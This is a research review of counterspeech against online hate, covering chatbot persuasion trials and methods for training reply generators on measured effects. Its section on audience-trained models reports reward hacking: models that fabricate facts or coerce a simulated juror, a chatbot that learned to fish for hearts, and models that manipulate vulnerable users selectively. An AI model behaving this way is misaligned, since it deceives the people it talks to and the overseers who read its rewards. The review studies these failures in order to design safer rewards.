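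| Outcome | Dialogue compared with unrelated chat | Dialogue compared with bare rebuke | Bare rebuke compared with unrelated chat (by subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the theory | −13.1 | −9.3 | −3.8 |
| Favourability towards Jews, all participants | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Favourability towards Jews, 266 participants who began below 50 | +7.3 | +6.1 | +1.3 |

The bare rebuke lowered belief less than a third as much as the dialogue did. A second pair of experiments, reported by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) in *Dialogues on Democracy*, made a similar comparison among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Dialogues reduced their confidence in those claims more than a simple statement that the claims were wrong did.

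In the antisemitism experiment, the dialogue changed what people believed more than how they felt. Participants as a whole did not become significantly more favourable towards Jews. Those who began with an unfavourable view did become more favourable, and they are the participants most like people who write hateful posts. But there were only 266 of them across three groups, and the dialogue was somewhat less effective at changing the beliefs of the most antisemitic participants. The man in the housing thread claims that refugees get the flats and calls them parasites. These results suggest that evidence is more likely to weaken his belief in the claim than to reduce his contempt.

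### Facts, length and the messenger

*Just the facts* tested which part of the dialogue persuades people, in an experiment where 1,297 people each had one of eight versions of the conversation. Most of the changes made little difference, and Rabb and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the facts in the model's answers. Hopkins and colleagues found no significant difference between dialogues tailored with information and those tailored to a participant's values.

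The messenger seems to matter less in these dialogues than in the Twitter trials that varied the sender. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversation reduced conspiracy beliefs even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The Twitter messages relied on social pressure, which depends on who applies it, whereas evidence may persuade people no matter who presents it.

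A model's advantage over people also depends on how much it can write. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models and people tried to change the views of 6,923 participants in 18,978 text conversations. The models moved attitudes to UK policies by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for elite competitive debaters. The models wrote 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation.

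When the researchers limited a model to messages of about 55 words, sent at a human pace, it made about 12 claims and its effect fell by 4.2 points. It then did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Because the limit changed both speed and length, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of claims. The restricted model still had about six turns to answer objections, while the stranger in the housing thread has one turn and makes one checkable claim, that refugees wait on the same list.

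Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were poor at identifying which models produced made-up claims. Rewarding a generator for changing minds would therefore not train it to make accurate claims unless the developer also rewarded accuracy.

### How long the effects last

Most prejudice-reduction experiments can't show whether an effect lasts. Of the 319 light-touch studies that Paluck and colleagues found, only 8% measured outcomes a day or more after the intervention, and 1% did so a month later.

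The best-known evidence of a lasting effect comes from *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016), a field experiment in South Florida in which volunteers and staff from two LGBT organisations visited voters at home. According to PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*, 56 canvassers spoke with 501 voters, whom the researchers had randomly split into groups. A single conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The researchers measured this through an online survey that seemed unrelated to the visit, so voters had less reason to give answers that would please a canvasser. Transgender and non-transgender canvassers were about equally effective.

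The canvassers followed a planned series of questions and comments that led voters to consider life from a transgender person's point of view. Science Codex's *Brief face-to-face talk can shift anti-transgender attitudes* links this approach to "active processing", the theory that changes in attitude last longer when people think hard about a message. A canvasser can wait for an answer, follow it up and notice when a voter is only being polite.

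A one-line reply can invite the same effort as a doorstep conversation but can't ensure that anyone makes it. The analogical replies in the 2025 Twitter trial, which asked recipients to recall being attacked themselves, contained the central idea of such a conversation, but a recipient could scroll past one in a second. Broockman and Kalla later tested parts of their conversation separately and found that the effects did not simply add up, so researchers can't estimate a reply's effect by counting which parts it keeps.

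Evidence that the effects of chatbot dialogues last is mixed. In the 2024 conspiracy trial, the effect was still present after two months. Rabb and colleagues contacted their participants again after about five weeks, and 896 of the 1,224 responded. They report that about half of the initial change in belief remained, but this figure is hard to interpret because it rests on the same kind of calculation as the persistence of the Nigerian celebrity adverts' effects. They also compared the groups directly at follow-up and found a significant effect on belief, but not on favourability towards Jews among people who had begun with an unfavourable view. The improvement in favourability may have faded, or it may have been too small to detect in such a small group.

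The decline was steepest in the longest follow-up, in which 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

Different subjects and follow-up intervals may explain some of the difference between these studies' results. Someone who has learned that a conspiracy theory contradicts the evidence may not hear the theory again for months, whereas people hear new arguments about public policy all the time. Hatred of refugees is more like a policy opinion in this respect when a person's friends share it, and a single reply competes with everything else that person reads. Munger's rebukes on Twitter had no clear effect after two months.

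### When attitudes and actions diverge

Only 7% of the outcomes in the prejudice review were behavioural, and two thirds were survey answers about attitudes or beliefs. A developer who wants fewer hateful posts therefore needs to know whether changes in such answers predict changes in behaviour.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both attitudes and actions in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Participants spent about seven minutes talking to a model about a real petition, such as one on child poverty or facial recognition. They counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Other experiments also allow this comparison between attitudes and actions.

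| Experiment | Effect on attitudes or beliefs | Effect on an act |
|---|---|---|
| Petition conversations, second experiment | Support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations | Signing rose by 19.7 percentage points |
| Models against professional canvassers | Models moved policy attitudes by about 13 points, canvassers by 7 | Donations rose by 21 pence of a £1 bonus after talking to a model, and by 7 pence after talking to a canvasser |
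| Dialogues against a conspiracy theory | Belief fell substantially | Participants' mock social media posts improved greatly |
| Dialogues in favour of a conspiracy theory | Belief rose substantially | Mock posts changed little |

The effect on signing was more than twice the effect on support. For a yes-or-no outcome, 19.7 percentage points is at least 0.39 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for support. But signing took a minute and the model had just asked for it, so it was easier than giving up a habit of posting insults. The effect on donations also faded, and about four and a half months later neither the models nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

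The canvasser results come from separate experiments, one about policies and one about giving to Save the Children. They show that models can outperform people at both changing attitudes and raising money, but not that the conversations that do most of one also do most of the other.

The petition study tested that question more directly by comparing ways of persuading people. Conditions that increased support for a petition more did not increase signing more. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These figures are imprecise because there were so few conditions. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 in the second.

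In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a combination of all the strategies. Training a generator on survey attitudes would therefore favour facts, while training it on signatures would favour a mixture that included asking people to make specific plans and commitments.

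The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support a petition, and increased signing mainly among those who did.

The experiments on conspiracy theories come closest to measuring what people post. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. Models could change beliefs in both directions, but only the debunking conversations had a large effect on participants' later social media posts. Measuring only beliefs would have missed much of this difference. Nobody published the posts, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have written the same things in front of their friends.

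Behaviour can also improve without a change in attitudes. Paluck and colleagues describe a football league in Iraq that added Muslim players to some Christian teams. Christians who had Muslim teammates were more likely to train with Muslims months later, although their answers about Muslims in general had not changed. In Nigeria, Christian and Muslim students who shared a 16-week computer course discriminated less in games designed to measure behaviour, but were no less prejudiced in surveys. These programmes lasted weeks, so their effects are a poor guide to how much a reply would do. But they show that a reward based on survey attitudes could miss a reduction in hostile behaviour.

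### Unasked and in public

Velez and colleagues measured how much less persuasive a chatbot is when users haven't agreed to a debate. They randomly assigned 3,160 people who used a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks to different groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject was relevant. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which a model openly tried to change their minds.

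The single open conversation changed attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. Eight weeks of passing mentions changed them by 0.034, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.07. This effect was smaller partly because 40% of the users never saw a mention. Adjusting for this, the researchers estimate an effect of 0.068 on people who did see one, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

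A public reply to a hateful post is about as short as those mentions and equally uninvited. It is also more confrontational, because the post's author knows somebody is contradicting him. That could make him more attentive or more defensive, and we can't tell which from the chatbot trial.

A longer conversation would solve the problem of length, but few people would accept an invitation to one. On Reddit, about 12% of the people invited to talk to a chatbot after a toxic comment took part. If the conversation changed their beliefs by 0.45 standard deviations, the average in the conspiracy trials, and the invitation had no effect on anyone else, the average change among everyone invited would be 0.054 standard deviations.

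Both routes point to effects of well under 0.1 standard deviations on an author's attitudes. The field trials of empathetic replies found effects of a similar size, around 0.1, but they measured later hateful posts instead of attitudes. A developer planning a trial should allow for an effect as small as 0.05, and would need about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The finding that facts change beliefs may carry over to replies, but researchers have hardly tested this. None of the large Twitter trials was designed to test factual replies. The Polish trial used them but did not record what the recipients posted next. A factual reply might have more effect on someone who has made a false claim about housing than on someone who has only posted a slur. The three-month effect of a doorstep conversation is a much weaker guide to the effect of replies, because a reply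 leaves out the questions, the answers and most of the effort.

The chatbot experiments also took place without an audience. In the housing thread, the man would have to admit his mistake in front of four hundred neighbours, which might make him defend it harder. He might also drop the subject because they are watching, even if he still believes what he wrote. Researchers could separate these effects by replying to some authors publicly and sending others the same text privately.

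The petition results may apply better to bystanders than to people who write hateful comments. Many of the neighbours may already dislike the man's comment without saying so, and in the petition study the people who acted on the message were mainly those who already agreed with it. A survey could miss this effect, as in Cypris's mock forum, so a developer who wanted to reward it would have to count what bystanders write.

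## Models trained on audience reactions

Developers have trained models on the reactions of voters, customers and chatbot users, some real and some simulated. The models usually got better at producing the rewarded reaction, and several became less truthful. No one appears to have trained a model on the reactions of people who read counterspeech, so these studies are the closest guide to what would happen if a model were rewarded for counterspeech's effects on readers.

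### Picking the best of ten replies

Suppose a generator drafts ten replies to the man in the housing thread, and a proxy reward picks the one to post. Each draft has a score and a true effect, such as the number of hateful posts it would prevent over the next month. If scores and effects are jointly normal (both have a bell-shaped spread, and a straight line describes the relationship between them) with correlation ρ, the average gain over posting a random draft is

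gain = 1.54 × ρ

in standard deviations of the true effect. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies 1.54 standard deviations above the average, and each standard deviation of score predicts ρ standard deviations of effect. A proxy with ρ = 0.2 therefore gains 0.31. A proxy with ρ = −0.4 loses 0.62, and the developer would do better to pick a draft at random.

These standard deviations measure differences between the drafts' effects, not between people. If the drafts' effects have a standard deviation of 0.1 posts a month, a gain of 0.31 standard deviations prevents about one more hateful post per author every 32 months.

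A proxy with ρ = 0.2 would pick the better of two drafts about 56% of the time. O'Keefe found that ratings of persuasive messages identified the more persuasive one 58% of the time, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.25. Nobody has measured ρ for counterspeech, and it could be negative.

As long as ρ stays fixed and positive, writing more drafts always increases the effect, though by less and less. With ρ = 0.2, the gain is 0.50 for the best of 100 drafts and 0.65 for the best of 1,000. The score rises much faster than the effect, so the proxy looks more successful than it is. Over-optimisation, in which the effect falls, requires some other failure.

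### Why training changes the correlation

The value of ρ depends on both the proxy and the replies being compared. Suppose the proxy is a politeness classifier. Among replies that people wrote, it gives low scores to insults, which tend to provoke the man, so ρ is positive. After some training, the generator stops writing insults. The remaining differences in score come from extra courtesies, which may irritate him, so ρ can turn negative even though the classifier hasn't changed. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) accordingly defines reward hacking in terms of a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the starting model's behaviour.

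Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline. Human judgements were too expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller proxies. They then raised the proxies' scores either by picking the best of n drafts or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the true reward R:

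best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. For the best of n drafts, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, choosing the best of ten drafts raises the true reward by 0.83. The gain peaks at 1.0 with about 150 drafts and falls to 0.75 with 22,000. Gao and colleagues fitted the first curve to data on up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

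Larger proxies and more data made the decline smaller. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. This is worrying for counterspeech, because the trial of generic and tailored replies on X had 2,664 authors in total, and one author's later behaviour is a far noisier signal than the error-free labels in this experiment. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model worked like stopping the training early, and did not improve the true reward available at a given distance from that model.

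Later research has found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions with a checklist as the reward. The model's true score on a different set of questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its checklist score kept rising, to 72%. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the pattern is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-n methods, and retraining the reward model on new feedback slows it with diminishing returns.

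A validation study cannot rule the problem out, because it measures ρ before training has changed it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), reward models that reasoned before answering did better on fixed tests than those that answered directly, but usually did worse when researchers trained a model against them.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of data to the account. They show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

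√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Whichever is smaller sets the limit. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling set by the data by only about 40%, and a developer with few comparisons should stop training early. In their tests, with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained at least 97% of the variation in gains. But the truth was again a reward model, so neither this study nor the 2022 one includes the gap between what a judge prefers and what a reply does to its readers.

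### A reward built from measured attitude change

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how conversations with AI changed people's political views. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models about political issues and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

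The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, which predicted how far a participant's view would move given the conversation so far. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. The researchers compared participants' attitudes after these conversations with attitudes after ordinary ones. They also tried fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, and telling one model to fabricate information.

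| Change to the Llama models | Persuasion (points out of 100) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Instruction to fabricate, compared with an instruction to use facts | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

The reward model raised the smallest Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the much larger GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations barely increased persuasion, so fine-tuning on replies that seemed to work may not improve counterspeech much.

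The loss of accuracy looks like a by-product. The reward model gave higher scores to replies with more checkable claims, and some of the extra claims were wrong. The model that Hackenburg and colleagues told to make things up was no more persuasive, so fabrication itself wasn't rewarded. But a reward for persuasion doesn't penalise errors either, so they accumulate. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

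This is the closest precedent for a counterspeech reward based on effects. It avoids much of the confounding that affects outcome classifiers trained on Reddit because a model wrote the replies, based mostly on the conversation itself, so differences between the replies it could have given at the same point were close to random.

Other features transfer less well. The conversations lasted about nine minutes, and a 200-word message from the same models was only about two thirds as persuasive as a conversation. The reward model was trained on attitudes recorded immediately afterwards, but only roughly 40% of the change in attitudes remained after a month. Training it also took about 21 times as many conversations as there were authors in the trial on X.

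The method helped less with commercial models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5, which their developers had already trained extensively. These models gained about 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such models write drafts that are more alike, so the reward model has less to choose between. A counterspeech generator would have the same problem if it kept producing versions of the same polite paragraph.

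### Simulated audiences

Measuring real people's reactions is slow, so many developers use a language model to simulate the audience. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 characters who compared two messages and chose one. The models learned to write the winning messages and, in the version described below, also to predict the characters' comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false content.

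| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou report a 188.6% rise in disinformation, which is the change from 1.7% to 4.8% in the fifth row. The test used 1,024 news stories, so that would be an increase from about 17 posts to 49. Each model wrote only three or four more misleading sales pitches, which could be chance. The Llama model's social media posts became more accurate. Populist language in election statements rose from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. One trained model replaced a vague line about defending the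 Constitution with an attack on the "radical progressive left".

More intensive training on a simulated listener does clearer damage. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey, rewarding them according to how much they raised a simulated juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. Because each case came with a fixed list of evidence, the researchers could identify invented facts. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model raised the belief of a juror who began at 10% by 49 percentage points. After training, it raised that belief by 86 points, and its fabrications increased from about one per trial to more than six. It also became more coercive, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief".

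#### How well simulated people match real ones

El and Zou checked one of their six results with human participants. The participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% from simulated customers. But the participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy.

Predicting what people do can be much harder for a model. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) used randomised tests in which the news site Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same article. When asked which of two headlines it would click, a model with 8 billion parameters picked the one with more clicks 53.7% of the time. It tended to pick headlines phrased as questions, but that phrasing reduced clicks. After training on click records from earlier tests, it was right 86.5% of the time. Claude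 Opus 5.5, a far larger model without that training, was right 72.1% of the time.

The 86.5% overstates how well the model would do on counterspeech, because the researchers tested only pairs with a clear difference in clicks, and few pairs of counterspeech replies would differ so clearly. Still, the gap between 53.7% and 86.5% shows that a simulated reader can miss a lot that it could learn from real outcomes.

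People who write hateful posts are probably harder to simulate than readers of headlines. Jung and An cite research in which simulated customers expressed half as much resistance as real people who had declined to buy. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that simulated participants in online debates changed their minds more often than real ones but by smaller amounts, and that the models failed to predict which comments people found most convincing. A generator trained on such an audience would learn to persuade people who are more reasonable than the man in the housing thread.

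Researchers still train models on simulated audiences. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, read a simulated listener's beliefs from the model's internal scores after every turn and use them as the reward. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) adds a reward that discourages simulated donors from agreeing and then backing out. That idea would suit counterspeech, where an author might delete one post and write another the next day. The paper leaves tests with real users to future work.

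### Real users' approval

Companies whose products have many users can train models on real reactions. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta used a reward model to train a model that writes Facebook adverts, and tested it on the platform. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model for Meta's chatbot, trained to predict whether a user would put a heart on a reply. Users do this for about one message in a thousand.

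Across ten versions of the chatbot not trained to earn hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts. The team then added this score to the training reward, alongside helpfulness and safety. In live tests, hearts rose by 9.7% when the score had a small weight and by 28% when it had a larger one, while the scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

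Under heavy optimisation, the chatbot also began ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart as they close a pleasant conversation, so the model had learned to say goodbye. Hearts did increase, as predicted, but they were not a reliable measure of satisfaction. A counterspeech reward based on deleted posts or likes could fail in the same way, even if the developer measured those outcomes perfectly.

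Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them to get good feedback. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved well with everyone else, so an average over all users would barely show the harm.

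### Which failures would carry over to counterspeech

ρ would also fall with any counterspeech reward, because training against an imperfect score causes the fall. One trained generator already writes something close to a stock reply. A model trained on effects measured only once would soon write replies unlike any in the data, and only new measurements could show whether those replies worked.

Only some of the inaccuracy would carry over to counterspeech, because persuasive chatbots became less accurate by adding claims, and a two-sentence reply has little room for them. But if accuracy fell by the same 2.22 percentage points, 10,000 replies with one claim each would contain about 220 more false claims. A false claim also does more harm in public. If the stranger were wrong about the housing list, the man could look it up and win the argument in front of four hundred neighbours.

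Whether a model learns to use inflammatory language depends on whose reactions it is rewarded for. Election statements became more populist because the simulated voters preferred populist ones. A counterspeech model rewarded for bystanders' likes could similarly learn to write scathing lines for people who already agree with the counterspeech. A reward based on the later posts of the person being answered would not have that effect unless scathing replies also made that person post less.

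Rewarding a model for reducing hateful posts risks encouraging intimidation, because the reward is the same whether people stop posting hate because they have reconsidered or because they are frightened. Wei and colleagues' list of deceptive and coercive strategies includes threats and social punishment. The generic warnings that did best on X, which mentioned employers and family, come close to both. Training could push such warnings further towards threats, and the number of hateful posts would still fall.

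To target vulnerable people, a model must be able to identify them. A generator that receives only the hateful post has little information about its author. Some experimental systems also receive the author's past comments, and a model with that information could learn which people yield when shamed or frightened.

### Training for accuracy as well as persuasion

Developers can also reward truthfulness, and some evidence suggests they can do so without making a model much less persuasive. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 percentage points, and the reward model lowered it by 2.22. If these effects add up, a Llama model with both would be about 2.7 percentage points more accurate and 2.6 points more persuasive than one with neither. The study found no sign that either method interfered with the other's effect on persuasion.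 This is the best evidence from real people, but the fine-tuning was not designed to improve accuracy and might help less if a model is already accurate.

Wei and colleagues tested ways to keep models from using forbidden strategies. Describing the strategies in the prompt and fine-tuning on clean examples both helped at first, but the benefit wore off as the models were trained to change beliefs. In some cases a model acknowledged in its written reasoning that a strategy was forbidden, then used it in its argument. Teaching the models to recognise invented facts made them nearly perfect at it but hardly changed how often they used deceptive or coercive strategies.

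Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy worked better. Models used these strategies 55% to 57% less, or 61% to 72% less if they had first learned from a stronger model's clean arguments. Coercion fell more than distortion. Persuasion still improved by 26% to 49%, compared with about 76% and 132% for the two models trained on belief alone.

Those reductions may be overstated. The same language model served as the juror, imposed the penalties and counted the violations afterwards, so the prosecutors could have learned to word violations in ways it didn't detect. A classifier's penalty is itself a proxy, and like any proxy it can become less reliable as models are trained against it.

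A truth constraint may reduce persuasiveness less in counterspeech than it did in those trials, because the facts usually support the reply. Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims when arguing about conspiracy theories. Its power to promote them fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, but its power to debunk them did not fall significantly. It had already made few false claims when debunking. They instructed the model rather than training it, and Wei and colleagues' results suggest that an instruction alone would not keep a model accurate after training for persuasion.

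Arguing for the truth may help even with people who are confident. In exploratory analyses, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models arguing for the truth had almost no advantage when a participant was 50% confident, but an advantage of around 17 percentage points at 90% confidence. The planned analyses found only limited evidence of any advantage.

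Checking each claim would not catch every deception. The constrained model still raised belief in conspiracy theories, apparently by selecting true but misleading facts. A counterspeech model could do the same in the housing thread by citing the one year in which refugees got hardly any flats. The claim would pass a fact-check but give the neighbours a false impression of the list.

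## How a reward could be built from measured effects

An outcome-grounded reward is based on what people do after a reply, compared with what they would have done without one. Most of what is needed to build such a reward already exists. Researchers have run randomised trials of replies, statisticians know how to learn from such trials, and Meta and X already train text generators on their users' reactions. The main obstacle is the large sample required, because one reply changes very little and people's behaviour varies a lot.

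### Outcomes and their weights

The developer has to decide what counts as an improvement for each audience. For the man in the housing thread, it could be fewer hateful posts over the next four weeks. For the nurse, it could be a higher rating on a 1-to-5 scale when a researcher asks whether the thread left her feeling supported. For the neighbours, it could be fewer new hateful comments under the story.

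Training needs a single number, so these outcomes must be weighted and added together. Suppose a mild reply prevents 0.5 of the man's hateful posts and has no effect on the nurse, while a scathing one provokes 0.2 extra posts but raises her answer by 0.3 points. If a one-point rise in her answer counts as much as preventing one hateful post, the mild reply scores 0.5 and the scathing reply scores 0.1. If it counts as much as preventing three, the scathing reply scores higher, with 0.7 to the mild reply's 0.5. No experiment can find the right weight, because choosing it means judging whose harm matters more.

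Developers shouldn't make that judgement alone. People from the groups under attack have a strong claim to set the nurse's weight, since they bear the harm and researchers have seldom asked them to evaluate replies. Whoever sets the weights should publish them before the trial, so that nobody can pick the ones that make a model look good. The developer should also report each outcome separately and check whether the same model wins under other reasonable weights.

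### Comparing a reply with silence

The trial then randomly assigns authors to get a reply or none, and the reward for a kind of reply is the average outcome among authors who got it minus the average among those who got no reply. A reward based on raw outcomes would also credit the generator with changes its replies didn't cause, such as deletions that would have happened anyway. In the trial of generic and tailored replies on X, Bär and colleagues found that 7.13% of authors who got no reply deleted their post.

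Subtracting the no-reply average also means that not replying scores zero. If replies to old posts that nobody reads score below zero, the model can learn not to reply to such posts.

Authors need not all have the same chance of a reply. A trial might give people with large followings a 75% chance and everyone else 50%. The inverse-probability estimator corrects for this by dividing each result by the chance of the assignment that produced it:

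effect = (1/n) × Σ [ W × Y / p − (1 − W) × Y / (1 − p) ]

W is 1 for an author who got a reply and 0 for one who didn't, p is the author's chance of getting a reply, Y is the outcome and n is the number of authors. Here is the calculation for four invented authors, where Y is the fall in hateful posts from one month to the next.

| Author | Chance of a reply | Reply sent? | Fall in hateful posts | Contribution |
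|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Yes | 2 | 2 / 0.5 = 4 |
| B | 50% | No | 1 | −1 / 0.5 = −2 |
| C | 75% | Yes | 3 | 3 / 0.75 = 4 |
| D | 75% | No | −1 (a rise) | 1 / 0.25 = 4 |

The contributions add up to 10, so the estimated effect is 2.5 hateful posts prevented per author. D had only a one-in-four chance of getting no reply, so his result counts four times, to represent similar authors who did get a reply. If his total had risen by two posts instead of one, the estimate would be 3.5. A real trial needs thousands of people so that one person's extra post doesn't change the estimate this much.

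#### Scoring a generator that was not in the trial

The generator keeps changing during training, and the developer can't run a trial after every update. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) shows how to estimate a new generator's results from an old trial. The method multiplies each outcome by the probability that the new generator would write that text, divided by the probability that the trial sent it. If the trial sent a stock reply half the time and the new generator would choose it 80% of the time, each outcome for that reply is multiplied by 1.6.

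This works for a handful of stock replies but quickly becomes unreliable for free text. If a reply has 40 tokens and training makes each of them 10% more likely, the whole reply becomes about 45 times as likely, so one author's behaviour counts as much as that of 45 people. The trial provides no evidence about replies it could never have sent.

A second version of the method reduces the noise by adding a model that predicts outcomes. If that model predicts eight hateful posts and the author writes nine, the weight of 45 applies only to the difference of one. Lin and colleagues prove that the estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are wrong, as long as the trial's probabilities are known. An outcome classifier trained on Reddit threads could therefore be useful. The errors it makes by treating correlation as cause would make the estimate noisier, but the randomised data would correct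 the bias.

Developers without a trial might use records of how people responded to past replies. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) proposes a way to correct such records for confounding, although many confounders in counterspeech go unrecorded.

#### When one reply reaches several authors

Both estimators assume that an author's behaviour doesn't depend on the replies other authors get. This assumption fails if the man and his friend have both posted in the housing thread, because each will read the reply to the other. Randomising whole threads would help. For the Nigerian celebrity adverts, Jahani and colleagues grouped 80,154 people into 4,253 clusters of accounts that often mentioned one another and randomised the clusters. They then switched each person's assignment with a probability of 0.18, so that people in the same cluster differed in how many of their contacts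 could see the adverts.

A trial that gives everyone in a cluster the same assignment needs more people than one that assigns people individually, because members of a cluster resemble one another. With 19 people per cluster, about the average in Nigeria, and a correlation of 0.05 between members' outcomes, it would need 1.9 times as many.

### What one percentage point costs

If 7.13% of authors delete their post when no one replies, a trial needs the following sample sizes for an 80% chance of detecting an increase in that rate at the 5% significance level.

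| Increase in deletion | Deletion rate with a reply | Authors needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 7.63% | 43,000 |
| 1 point | 8.13% | 11,000 |
| 2 points | 9.13% | 2,900 |
| 3.6 points (the effect of perspective-based replies in the 2025 trial) | 10.73% | 980 |

Detecting a one-point rise therefore takes about 22,000 authors. Bär and colleagues recruited 2,778 in seven weeks. At that pace, recruiting 22,000 would take more than a year, and comparing ten different replies with silence would take about six years. A platform could recruit much faster because it can see every post as it appears.

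These numbers also show why a developer can't usefully train on one author's behaviour at a time. If one author gets a reply that raises deletion by one percentage point and another gets no reply, 86% of the time either both delete or neither does. In the other 14% of such pairs, only one author deletes, and in just 54% of those cases it is the one who got the reply. A generator updated after each pair would learn almost entirely from chance.

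Researchers can learn more from each author in a trial by varying several features of the reply independently. In a trial with 22,000 replies, half could be short and half long, half could name the group under attack and half not, and half could ask a question. Every comparison would then use all 22,000 replies. The averages would mislead, however, if one feature's effect depended on another, for example if naming the group helped only in short replies. The trial would still need a group that received no reply, to show whether any version works better than not replying.

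### Training in two stages

The practical way to handle noise is to separate training from testing. The developer pools the results of past trials and fits a reward model that predicts how a reply will affect an early outcome, such as hateful posts in the first week. The developer then trains the generator against that model and runs a new trial comparing it with the old generator and with no reply. If the new generator passes, the developer adds its results to the pool for the next round. Hackenburg's team followed much of this process when they trained a reward model on measured attitude change and used it to choose replies in political conversations.

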